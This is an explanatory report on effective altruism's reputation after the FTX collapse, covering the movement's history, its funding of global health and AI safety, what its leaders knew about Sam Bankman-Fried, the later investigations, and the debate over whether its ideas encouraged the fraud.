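# Effective altruism's reputation since 2022: the arguments over its culture, candour and credibility

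## What is effective altruism, and what were the controversies of 2022 and 2023?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and act on the answer. It began around Oxford University in about 2009. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply its ideas. They give money to malaria charities, campaign against factory farming and try to prevent catastrophes such as pandemics. They have also funded and staffed much of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

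The movement got mostly friendly press until November 2022. That month FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Several smaller scandals followed, and people still argue over whether outsiders should trust the movement. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked it for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). In October The Economist put it on the cover and gave it a special issue as the most important idea of the century, according to Puel's *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that in November critics still accused it of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

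### The central idea

The movement's founding argument dates from 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to picture a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past would surely wade in, even if it ruined their shoes. But if a life matters equally wherever it is, distance makes no moral difference, and people in rich countries pass up similar rescues every day, because cheap goods like malaria nets save lives in poor ones. Singer repeated the case in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) and credited it with helping to inspire the Oxford students who started the movement.

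The pond example is an argument for giving, and effective altruists add that it matters enormously where the money goes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that insecticide-treated nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in countries like the United States and Britain will typically spend over $1 million to save one, roughly 180 times as much. $5,500 is a lot more than the price of a pair of shoes, and the estimate relies on a good deal of modelling, but even if it were ten times too low, those governments would still be spending about 18 times as much per life.

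*Effective altruism in depth* lists four principles behind the search for such gaps: taking differences of scale seriously, giving no extra weight to people for being nearby or similar to oneself, seeking the truth rather than defending what one already believes, and recognising that money spent on one thing is not available for another. These principles don't specify how much a person must give. According to *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the same website, members need only believe that helping others matters and that, other things equal, more good is better than less. So there are religious effective altruists as well as many utilitarians (people who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing). Both pages also reject the idea that the ends justify the means, though their current wording was written after FTX collapsed.

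### Oxford, and the organisations that came out of it

In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set up Giving What We Can with his colleague William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 64 people joined in the first year, with pledges worth $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a working life. The two projects needed a shared legal parent organisation before they could pay staff. They needed a name for it, and also one for the people involved, who had been using the term "super-hardcore do-gooder". According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen of those involved voted on 3 December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The founders had not meant the Centre to have a public face, but the term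 "effective altruism" spread to the whole movement.

A handful of organisations come up again and again in the disputes that followed:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the main conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum, where members argue with one another in public, and supports local groups. It has no authority over anyone; the movement has no membership rules and no leader.
- Effective Ventures was the legal parent of CEA, 80,000 Hours and several other EA organisations when FTX collapsed.
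- GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health. More than 150,000 donors have used its research to give over $2 billion.
- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the movement's largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, as GiveWell (2017) explains. It had helped the couple give away over $4 billion by the time of the change of name, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.
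- LessWrong is the website at the centre of the rationalist community, a set of people concerned with reasoning well and with the risks of AI. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism without being the same thing.
- The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford, studied threats to human survival.
- Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, is not an EA organisation, but its president, Daniela Amodei, has close ties to the movement, according to Puel, who also cites an estimate that the company could steer up to $156 billion into philanthropy.

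Earning to give, an early piece of career advice, matters a great deal for what happened in 2022. It means taking a well-paid job, in finance for instance, to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that a banker who pays the salaries of several charity workers may do more good than one extra charity worker. *Frequent questions & honest objections* concedes that people in the movement "sometimes overemphasized" the practice in its early days and now presents it as one option among many.

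### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruists choose causes by asking how large a problem is, how neglected it is and how much extra money or work would help. Global health ranks high because the disease burden is huge and the remedies are cheap. Farm animal welfare ranks high because it is neglected. Americans kill about ten billion land animals a year for food, most of them from factory farms, yet they give around $5 billion a year to pet shelters and $97 million to advocacy against factory farming, according to *Effective altruism in depth*. Campaigners funded by effective altruists have obtained more than 2,500 commitments from companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The same reasoning favours preventing pandemics. The United States spends about $8 billion a year on this and some $280 billion on counterterrorism, though terrorists have killed around 500,000 people in fifty years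 and COVID-19 killed over 21 million.

The movement took up AI, which looks like the odd one out here, partly because of who its early members were. The rationalists and researchers at Bostrom's institute were worrying about machines more capable than humans before the movement had a name, and from the late 2000s their circle was merging with the charity circle. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wide public in 2014. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and people from the movement helped start safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

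Many of them also had a philosophical reason, longtermism, which is the view that protecting people who will live far in the future is a leading moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than have ever lived. If they count as much as people alive today, then human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now living, because it would also prevent all those future lives, and even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Critics object that nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing extinction, and the movement concedes this on its own website. Not everyone in the movement is a longtermist, and people don't have to be longtermists to work on AI safety. Somebody who expects AI to match human abilities within a decade or two has reason enough to worry about people already born. The neglect argument also applies here, because a few thousand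 researchers work on making AI systems do what people intend, while hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, work on making the systems more powerful.

Coefficient Giving increased its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the building of the field from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). For comparison, Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the organisation's giving to all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion, a record.

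AI safety has joined global health work, such as malaria nets, at the top of the movement's spending, though hostile accounts tend to mention only AI. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). In November 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for the three years to 2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

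### The summer of 2022

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers. It received publicity that moral philosophers rarely get. Time put the movement on its cover, The New Yorker ran a long profile of MacAskill, and Elon Musk recommended the book as "a close match for my philosophy".

Bankman-Fried, then 30, was the movement's other public face that summer. MacAskill had explained earning to give to him when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he had gone into trading. By 2022, estimates put his fortune at around $16 billion, and he was promising to give nearly all of it away. He "tried to brand himself" as the world's most generous billionaire, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). His success was a powerful advertisement for the movement's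 advice to young people to get rich and give the money away.

He funded longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to pay for ambitious projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* (2022). The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and up to $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, and by 1 September it had committed $160 million in grants and investments. Within months, a new donor had become one of the movement's largest, committing about as much as Open Philanthropy committed to its main AI safety programmes in the whole of 2024.

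### How FTX collapsed

Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit, in 2017. In 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where members of the public could deposit money and buy and sell cryptocurrencies. By 2022 it had over a million users and was the third largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world by volume. An exchange is supposed to hold its customers' deposits rather than invest them, and FTX's terms of service forbade lending them to Alameda.

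FTX lent its customers' deposits to Alameda anyway. An exchange normally sells a trader's holdings automatically once losses use up the collateral, but Alameda had a secret exemption. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), colleagues altered FTX's code on Bankman-Fried's orders so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. Bankman-Fried spent the customers' money on investments, property and political donations to both parties. He also used it to repay billions of dollars that Alameda owed to outside lenders, after Alameda lost heavily on trades in May and June 2022.

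FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk reported that about 40 per cent of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets consisted of FTT, a token issued by FTX. Alameda's wealth therefore depended on confidence in FTX. Outsiders did not yet know that FTX's solvency also depended on Alameda. A few days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its own FTT, worth about $529 million. The token's price fell, and customers withdrew about $6 billion from FTX. On 8 November FTX could no longer pay, and Zhao signed a non-binding agreement to buy it. FTT lost 80 per cent of its value that day. Binance examined FTX's books and dropped the deal on 9 November. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned.

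The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. They wrote in an open letter that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund, and that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. MacAskill, who had advised the fund, was among the signatories.

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried in December at the request of the United States and extradited him later that month (Fortune, 2024). Three of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified that he had directed the fraud. After a month-long trial, a jury convicted him on 2 November 2023 on all seven counts: two of wire fraud, two of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and one each of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering.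 On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit over $11 billion. Prosecutors said he stole more than $8 billion from customers, $1.7 billion from investors in FTX and $1.3 billion from Alameda's lenders.

### The controversies that followed

FTX alone would have been enough to start an argument about the movement, but five more stories reached the press or the movement's own forums within about a year.

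In December 2022 critics criticised Effective Ventures for having bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue earlier that year for about £15 million. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In February 2023 Time published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse by men in and around the movement. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who helped to run LessWrong, posted former workers' allegations of mistreatment at Nonlinear, a small charity that supports AI safety projects. Nonlinear's founders disputed the allegations. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to the movement, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week.

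These controversies have little in common beyond their timing and the effective altruism label. One was a property purchase by a central organisation, one was about an email one man wrote before the movement existed, and the last was a boardroom fight at a company that effective altruists did not run. Outsiders who saw only the headlines could hardly be expected to tell them apart, and many people inside the movement found it hard too.

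### Reputation and trustworthiness

People who argue about effective altruism often switch between its reputation and its trustworthiness without distinguishing them. Its reputation is what outsiders believe about it, while its trustworthiness is whether they would be right to rely on what it says and does.

People trusted Bankman-Fried, but he was not honest with them. He repeatedly told customers, investors and the public that FTX kept deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets, and that Alameda got no special treatment. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York lists these assurances, all of which were false. He needed his good reputation to sustain the fraud, because customers who doubted him would have withdrawn their money, as they did when they began to lose trust in him.

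The reverse case is Metaculus, a forecasting website that effective altruists like to cite and most people have never heard of. It pools the predictions of hundreds of forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. It put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 47 per cent by mid-January 2022 and at 80 per cent shortly before the invasion on 24 February, while many much better-known pundits were sure it would not happen. One good forecast could be luck, but Metaculus publishes its forecasts, including the misses, so people who know nothing of its reputation can check how reliable it is.

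After November 2022, the movement's name appeared repeatedly in stories about one of the largest frauds in history, which affects its reputation regardless of what its members did. It is harder to judge from the same events whether the movement is trustworthy. Bankman-Fried was the one who lied to customers, and how far his lies count against anyone else depends a good deal on what the movement's leaders had heard about him, and when.

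## What did the movement's leaders know about Bankman-Fried, and how did they answer for it?

By the end of 2018, several of the movement's senior figures had heard that Bankman-Fried was a reckless manager. Some of his former colleagues say those figures had also heard that he was dishonest. Nobody has produced evidence that any of them knew he was stealing from FTX's customers. So the argument has mostly been about how much the leaders had heard about his dishonesty and why they took so long to discuss it in public.

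### The split at Alameda Research

Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, started in the autumn of 2017 as a project of the movement. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of CEA. They planned to give half the profits to EA causes, and nearly everyone they hired at first was an effective altruist. Two of the movement's donors supplied the early money. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million in cryptocurrency. Much of what outsiders know about the firm's first year comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023. The article drew on documents from the time and interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous.

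Within months the firm had lost track of its own money. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that nobody had a clear record of the trades and that Bankman-Fried treated all the firm's capital as one pool. In early April 2018 four executives called him to a meeting in Berkeley. In their planning document they accused him of gross negligence, of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors how badly the firm was doing. They also wrote that they did not trust him to meet investors alone, and that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out if he resigned and threatened to leave if he didn't. The next day he told them he was staying. All four resigned, and about half of the firm's 30 employees left too.

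In a version of the story that spread later, the managers quit because Bankman-Fried refused to tell investors that Alameda had mislaid $4 million. The columnist Matt Levine took it from Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*. One of the people who resigned wrote in a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that they had checked the agenda for the meeting and found nothing about the missing money. The managers had a longer list of grievances, and different people seem to have left for different reasons, so it is harder to work out which complaints the movement's leaders heard.

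### What the leaders heard

Four of TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund, in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. Mac Aulay raised Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his relationships with subordinates and his taking sole ownership of the firm after promising to share it. TIME also read emails in which senior members were debating, by the end of 2018, whether he should stay on CEA's board. One wrote that they had raised his trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, and that MacAskill had dismissed the worry as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019.

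That email is probably the most important evidence in the article, because its author wrote it years before the collapse, without hindsight. The interviews are weaker evidence, because by 2023 anyone who had quarrelled with Bankman-Fried had a reason to remember having seen through him. Semafor had reported an early argument about his character before TIME did, in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*, which came out the week after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

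The evidence that leaders knew about Bankman-Fried's conduct is different for bad management, dishonesty and fraud. They certainly knew about the bad management. MacAskill says people who had left described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down.

The evidence that the leaders were warned about dishonesty is fairly strong but disputed. TIME's sources maintained that MacAskill and Beckstead heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and that colleagues had caught him lying. Every item on MacAskill's list is about competence or appetite for risk, and a commenter on his post asked him to explain why it didn't mention dishonesty. Both accounts could be honest. MacAskill regarded one investor as his most reliable source on the dispute, and that investor may have cared more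 about losses than about lies. But the email fits TIME's version better, since its author described a complaint about trustworthiness.

There is no evidence that the movement's leaders knew about the fraud. Prosecutors dated the start of the crime to 2019, the year Bankman-Fried founded FTX, and none of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 claims to have told anyone about a specific crime. People who quit Alameda before then knew about his character, but as Ben West, who left in the split, points out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, they could not have known first-hand about FTX's improper dealings with Alameda because FTX did not yet exist.

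The 2018 managers accused Bankman-Fried of misleading investors. One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that lying to investors is more or less fraud, so leaders may have had good reason to suspect a fraud against Alameda's backers well before there was one against FTX's customers. The evidence does not establish this. TIME did not report that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky ever saw the managers' document, and a warning that he was untrustworthy is much vaguer than a warning that he was giving investors false numbers. Still, the accusation is a reason to be careful with the sentence "nobody knew about the fraud", which usually refers only to the customers' money.

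In November 2021, another commenter estimated the risk that FTX would lose customers' funds at 10 per cent a year, and in March 2022 they lowered the estimate to 5 per cent. They were thinking of hacks and bad investments rather than theft. They had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens, and had argued for keeping the FTX name off the Future Fund. They told one person all of this, but when they checked later, that person had forgotten most of it. The best public forecast was more reassuring. In March 2022, Metaculus, a forecasting site that had done well on Ukraine, gave a 1.3 per cent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year.

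### MacAskill's explanations

MacAskill responded on Twitter on the night of 11 November 2022, the day of the bankruptcy filing, and reposted the thread on the EA Forum the next day as *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). He wrote that FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customer deposits to rescue Alameda, and that if so they had abandoned the movement's principles. He said he was furious with Bankman-Fried and with himself for "falling for this deception", and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He didn't mention the 2018 split.

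Milan Griffes, a forum member, asked MacAskill what checks he had made before advising the Future Fund, and whether he had known about the dispute at Alameda. On 13 November Mac Aulay's husband wrote that she and many others had left Alameda at least partly over Bankman-Fried's business ethics. Stuart Buck replied that in that case MacAskill could hardly have been unaware of the concerns, and owed people an explanation of why he had stayed so close to Bankman-Fried.

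MacAskill did not give a detailed public account until 17 months after FTX collapsed. When TIME sent its questions, he and Beckstead declined to answer in detail, citing an investigation then in progress, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill later explained that his own lawyers had first told him to say nothing. By March 2023 he had a blog post ready, but the law firm running the investigation strongly objected because it thought his account could influence other witnesses. As he remembers it, the firm's lawyers said they might resign if he published.

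In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures also required its staff and board members to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. It loosened the rule in late December and again in February 2023. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Zachary Robinson, chief executive of its American arm, said he thought the policy had "seriously worsened community sense-making" and reduced trust in leaders. He admitted that when the charity pressed its lawyers for their reasons, the advice often turned out to be too broad. He was still unsure whether the policy was a mistake, because it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits. His uncertainty is reasonable, but the lawyers were judging the legal risk to their clients, and nobody was responsible for weighing the damage that silence was doing to the movement's credibility.

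MacAskill finally gave his account in April 2024, in podcast interviews and a Forum post. He said in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024) that he had heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, had not taken sides, and had mostly been in touch with the people who left. They expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX instead made billions and leading venture capital firms invested, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

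MacAskill had some good evidence for this. The investor closest to the dispute reduced their investment in Alameda but kept some money in it, and told him there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board. Former Alameda people went on to advise the Future Fund, take its grants or trade on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings on FTX. After the collapse, one of the core people who had left in 2018 wrote to MacAskill that they were as surprised as anyone. MacAskill thought this person was probably the most hostile to Bankman-Fried. Another former employee recalled having "conceded epistemic defeat". MacAskill showed the main paragraphs of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

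FTX's success answered only the complaint about Bankman-Fried's trading, that he would lose all the money. It had no bearing on the complaint that he lied to investors, and may even have been a reason to worry more. The venture capitalists' approval doesn't help much either, and MacAskill now accepts that investors and the financial press can't be relied on to detect fraud. Another commenter objected that the friendly behaviour of former critics was worthless as evidence, because by 2022 Bankman-Fried was paying for a large share of the movement's work and people who kept their distance were giving up money. "Worthless" seems too strong, since some of them left their own savings on the exchange, but it does apply to those who took grants or jobs.

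Bouscal had also told TIME that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. She was waiting with Mac Aulay at an airport during the call and spoke to her straight afterwards. On the podcast, MacAskill said he had contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He remembered the call as being about something other than Alameda. Some commenters found that hard to believe, while others thought the former Alameda staff were less reliable. Both accounts are second-hand in a way, since Bouscal heard about the call from Mac Aulay and the public has heard Mac Aulay's view only through MacAskill.

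MacAskill's support for Bankman-Fried in 2022 is better documented, because some of it came out in a lawsuit. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!" MacAskill said in 2024 that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a profitable investment and that he had only wanted to let the two talk. MacAskill had also praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, though he had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where FTX's staff lived. Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse there with nine others. MacAskill reasoned that a tenth of its price was about 0.01 per cent of Bankman-Fried's wealth, and so compatible with giving away 99 per cent. He now says he hates having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation at all.

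MacAskill could have given Musk a cooler answer without suspecting Bankman-Fried of a crime. Accusing someone of fraud takes strong evidence, but ceasing to vouch for them takes much less, and what MacAskill had heard by 2019 was arguably enough for that. In the comments on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, a post by Kagan, a former Effective Ventures board member, someone asked whether there had been enough to "downplay and disassociate". Another member replied that rumour mills are bad at detecting fraud, and that a bank which relied on them would be in trouble. That is true, but it doesn't address whether there was enough reason to stop endorsing him.

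### The investigation, the regulator and the repayment

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz in December 2022 to investigate its relationship with FTX. The charity didn't yet know what had happened or who might sue, and it wanted to satisfy the regulator and find out whether anyone in an influential position had been involved in wrongdoing. Mintz's lawyers held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Robinson announced on 13 December, in *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, from employees to trustees, knew of the criminal fraud for which Bankman-Fried had been convicted. The next day Halperin (2023), the lawyer in charge and a former federal prosecutor in the office that convicted Bankman-Fried, called the summary "100% true and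 accurate".

This is good evidence that the trustees didn't know about the stolen deposits, since an investigator with access to internal messages would have had a decent chance of finding one who did. But the finding covers only Effective Ventures, where MacAskill and Beckstead were trustees, and not Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked. It also covers only knowledge of the crime, which nobody had seriously accused the trustees of having. TIME's sources alleged that they knew Bankman-Fried was dishonest and took his money anyway. Robinson acknowledged in the same post that knowledge of criminal activity "isn't the only concern", but Effective Ventures has published nothing else from the investigation. Robinson said that the details could expose people who had spoken in confidence, and that publishing them could waive the charity's legal privilege, the right to keep its communications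 with its lawyers out of court.

The British half of Effective Ventures also had to answer to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The charity reported itself on 19 November 2022, and the regulator opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. The case closed on 22 May 2024. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets. They had set aside the FTX money and cleared their handling of it with the National Crime Agency.

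The regulator was less happy with how the charity had worked before the collapse. Beckstead was running the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was advising its Future Fund while both sat on the board of the charity, which took the foundation's money, and it was not always clear which body they were acting for. Until October 2022 new trustees didn't have to declare possible conflicts of interest. The charity also did not follow its own financial rules. But the Charity Commission (2024) found no improper conduct by the trustees and no sign that they had mismanaged a conflict. One reader of Gledhill's *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024), the charity's own post about the outcome, was frustrated that a movement which criticises other charities for being ineffective had let one of its core organisations go without basic controls. The regulator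 was examining the charity's assets and governance, and did not set out to establish what MacAskill or Beckstead had heard in 2018.

In settlements that Robinson announced in December 2023, the British and American charities that make up Effective Ventures paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503.16 and the American one about $22.5 million. Some of their projects had also spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but never sent, which Robinson called embarrassing.

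MacAskill and Beckstead took no part in Effective Ventures' decisions about FTX after the collapse and later left its board. By October 2024, every board seat in both countries had changed hands. Not all of the departures were related to FTX; Robinson lists burnout, disagreements and a misconduct case among the reasons. The boards also decided to break up Effective Ventures so that a scandal at one project would no longer affect a dozen others.

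Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that this would have exposed FTX, which he thinks would have required expert auditors. The commercial database the charity uses relies mainly on court cases and published reports of misconduct, and it would presumably have had little on Bankman-Fried before November 2022. The charity also now gives more weight to judgments of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. This smaller change looks more useful, because Mac Aulay and her colleagues were offering such judgments in 2018.

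### The dispute over a public inquiry

Members of the EA Forum had been calling for an independent inquiry all along. Tyrone-Jay Barugh proposed hiring an investigator to find out whether key figures knew about the fraud. An anonymous member wanted a broader investigation into how the leadership had handled Bankman-Fried and FTX, and Rob Bensinger asked why nobody had carried out a post-mortem. Mintz has answered Barugh's question, at least for Effective Ventures, but the other two calls remain unanswered.

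The sharpest case for an inquiry is in the comments on MacAskill's post. One commenter observed that a company in a scandal usually throws out everyone near it, without much regard for guilt. This is unfair, but it shows outsiders that the company takes the matter seriously, and it makes an investigation less necessary. The movement had declined to do that to MacAskill and Beckstead because it would be unfair and not very truth-seeking. The commenter argued that it therefore could not also refuse a truth-seeking investigation on the ground that companies in a crisis don't hold them. The commenter also pointed out that most charities have to satisfy a range of outside donors. Effective Ventures had one donor that really mattered, Open Philanthropy, which was practically an insider, so outsiders had little reason to believe the movement when it cleared itself.

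Another member took nearly the opposite view, arguing that Bankman-Fried had defrauded the movement along with everyone else and that public soul-searching would only blur the distinction between him and his victims. The press tends to report lawsuits when they are filed but not when they are dismissed, so even a baseless claim could do lasting harm. A plaintiff could also force organisations to hand over embarrassing documents unrelated to any crime.

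Robinson set out the official case against an inquiry in October 2024. He wrote that an inquiry could aim to restore trust by finding out who knew what, or to improve the movement's practices through something more like an air-crash investigation. He expected it to fail at both. Journalists, authors and prosecutors had already examined the story. People with private information would take a legal or personal risk by talking, and might agree only if the investigator kept the findings vague and anonymous, which would defeat the purpose. Sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and one from outside might not understand it. Mintz and related legal work had already cost over $750,000, not counting staff time.

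The problem with witnesses is real, since a private investigator can't compel anyone to speak. The claim that everything is already out is much weaker. Prosecutors had to prove what Bankman-Fried did to customers, investors and lenders. They didn't need to establish what he or anyone else told three philanthropists about his character in 2018. The cost isn't much of an obstacle either, at under 3 per cent of what the charities repaid, and the legal risk was highest before the settlements. Effective Ventures could in principle have asked Mintz, which had already done the interviews, for a short statement in 2024 on what its trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty and what they did about it. The charity's lawyers might still have advised against it because of privilege, but that advice would be about protecting the charity, and outsiders are entitled to draw their own conclusions from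 it.

Several questions therefore remain open:

- Did anyone tell MacAskill in plain terms that Bankman-Fried lied? TIME's sources say so, and his own accounts leave it out.
- What did Beckstead make of the warnings when he agreed to run Bankman-Fried's foundation in 2021? He had more reason than anyone to check, and a commenter asked MacAskill at length what checks the two of them had made. MacAskill has since said that knowing how badly FTX was run, with no functioning board and no chief financial officer, would have helped more than any gossip about its founder. It isn't clear whether anyone at the Future Fund asked.
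- Why did Bankman-Fried leave CEA's board? MacAskill describes an ordinary reform of the board in mid-2019, though he adds that one reason an employee gave for the change was that CEA now employed people from Alameda who were unhappy with him. One of TIME's sources said that CEA had held an internal investigation that year into its links with Alameda, partly run by MacAskill. CEA did not answer TIME's questions about his departure.

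### Caroline Ellison at Manifund

In September 2026 the movement again had to decide how to treat someone from FTX, this time with the facts on the record. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, had by then testified against Bankman-Fried and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. On 11 September, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced that Manifund, a small EA funding body, had hired her to work on its funding platform and research how to direct donations. She had started a trial on 13 July and become a full-time employee on 10 August. For two months she had published research and helped Manifund's users under the name "Carol", which is why the announcement lists her by that name.

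Austin Chen, who hired Ellison, said he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had supported his earlier work, and that he believed in redemption. He thought her humble and hardworking, and she had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. He knew that recruiting someone from FTX for her financial expertise would sound bad. He apologised for the "minor deception" of the pseudonym but still endorsed it, and invited sceptics to inspect Manifund's accounts, its source code and Ellison's contributions to it. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her. She had not wanted a public announcement during a trial period that might have ended a month later.

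Commenters objected within hours. Cate Hall called the decision "truly terrible judgment" and predicted it would damage other EA organisations as well as Manifund. Another commenter noted that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered other candidates.

There is a decent case for hiring her. Ellison confessed, and people who have served their sentences need to work somewhere. Nobody at Manifund could claim not to have known about her record, as the movement's leaders had claimed about Bankman-Fried. The pseudonym is harder to defend. Manifund handles other people's money, and for two months its users dealt with a woman convicted of a huge financial fraud without the chance to decide whether they minded. Chen could have kept her work trial private and kept her away from users until he was ready to name her. Publishing the source code afterwards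 doesn't quite make up for it, because people would have wanted to know who was answering their questions.

Hall was right about the wider damage at least once. Jacobin published *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) on 23 November under a picture of Ellison leaving court, and wrote in the caption that Manifund had hired her "against considerable uproar".

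## Did the movement's ideas make the fraud more likely?

Probably somewhat, but less than the popular version of the argument suggests, and partly by a different route. In that version, effective altruists think the ends justify the means, so one of them stole for the greater good. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Bankman-Fried believed in maximising expected value, with no aversion to risk.
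2. The movement taught him this belief, or rewarded him for it.
3. The belief permits fraud when the expected gain is large enough.
4. The belief in fact moved him, and he wasn't simply greedy, reckless or frightened.

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probability. Someone with no aversion to risk thinks a 50 per cent chance of saving 200 lives is as good as saving 100 for certain. There is very good evidence that Bankman-Fried believed this, but the evidence that he stole because of it is much more mixed.

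### The repeated bet

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022 for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", meaning that, like Jeremy Bentham, he counted only total happiness. Cowen asked whether such a person should be neutral about risks to social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," he replied.

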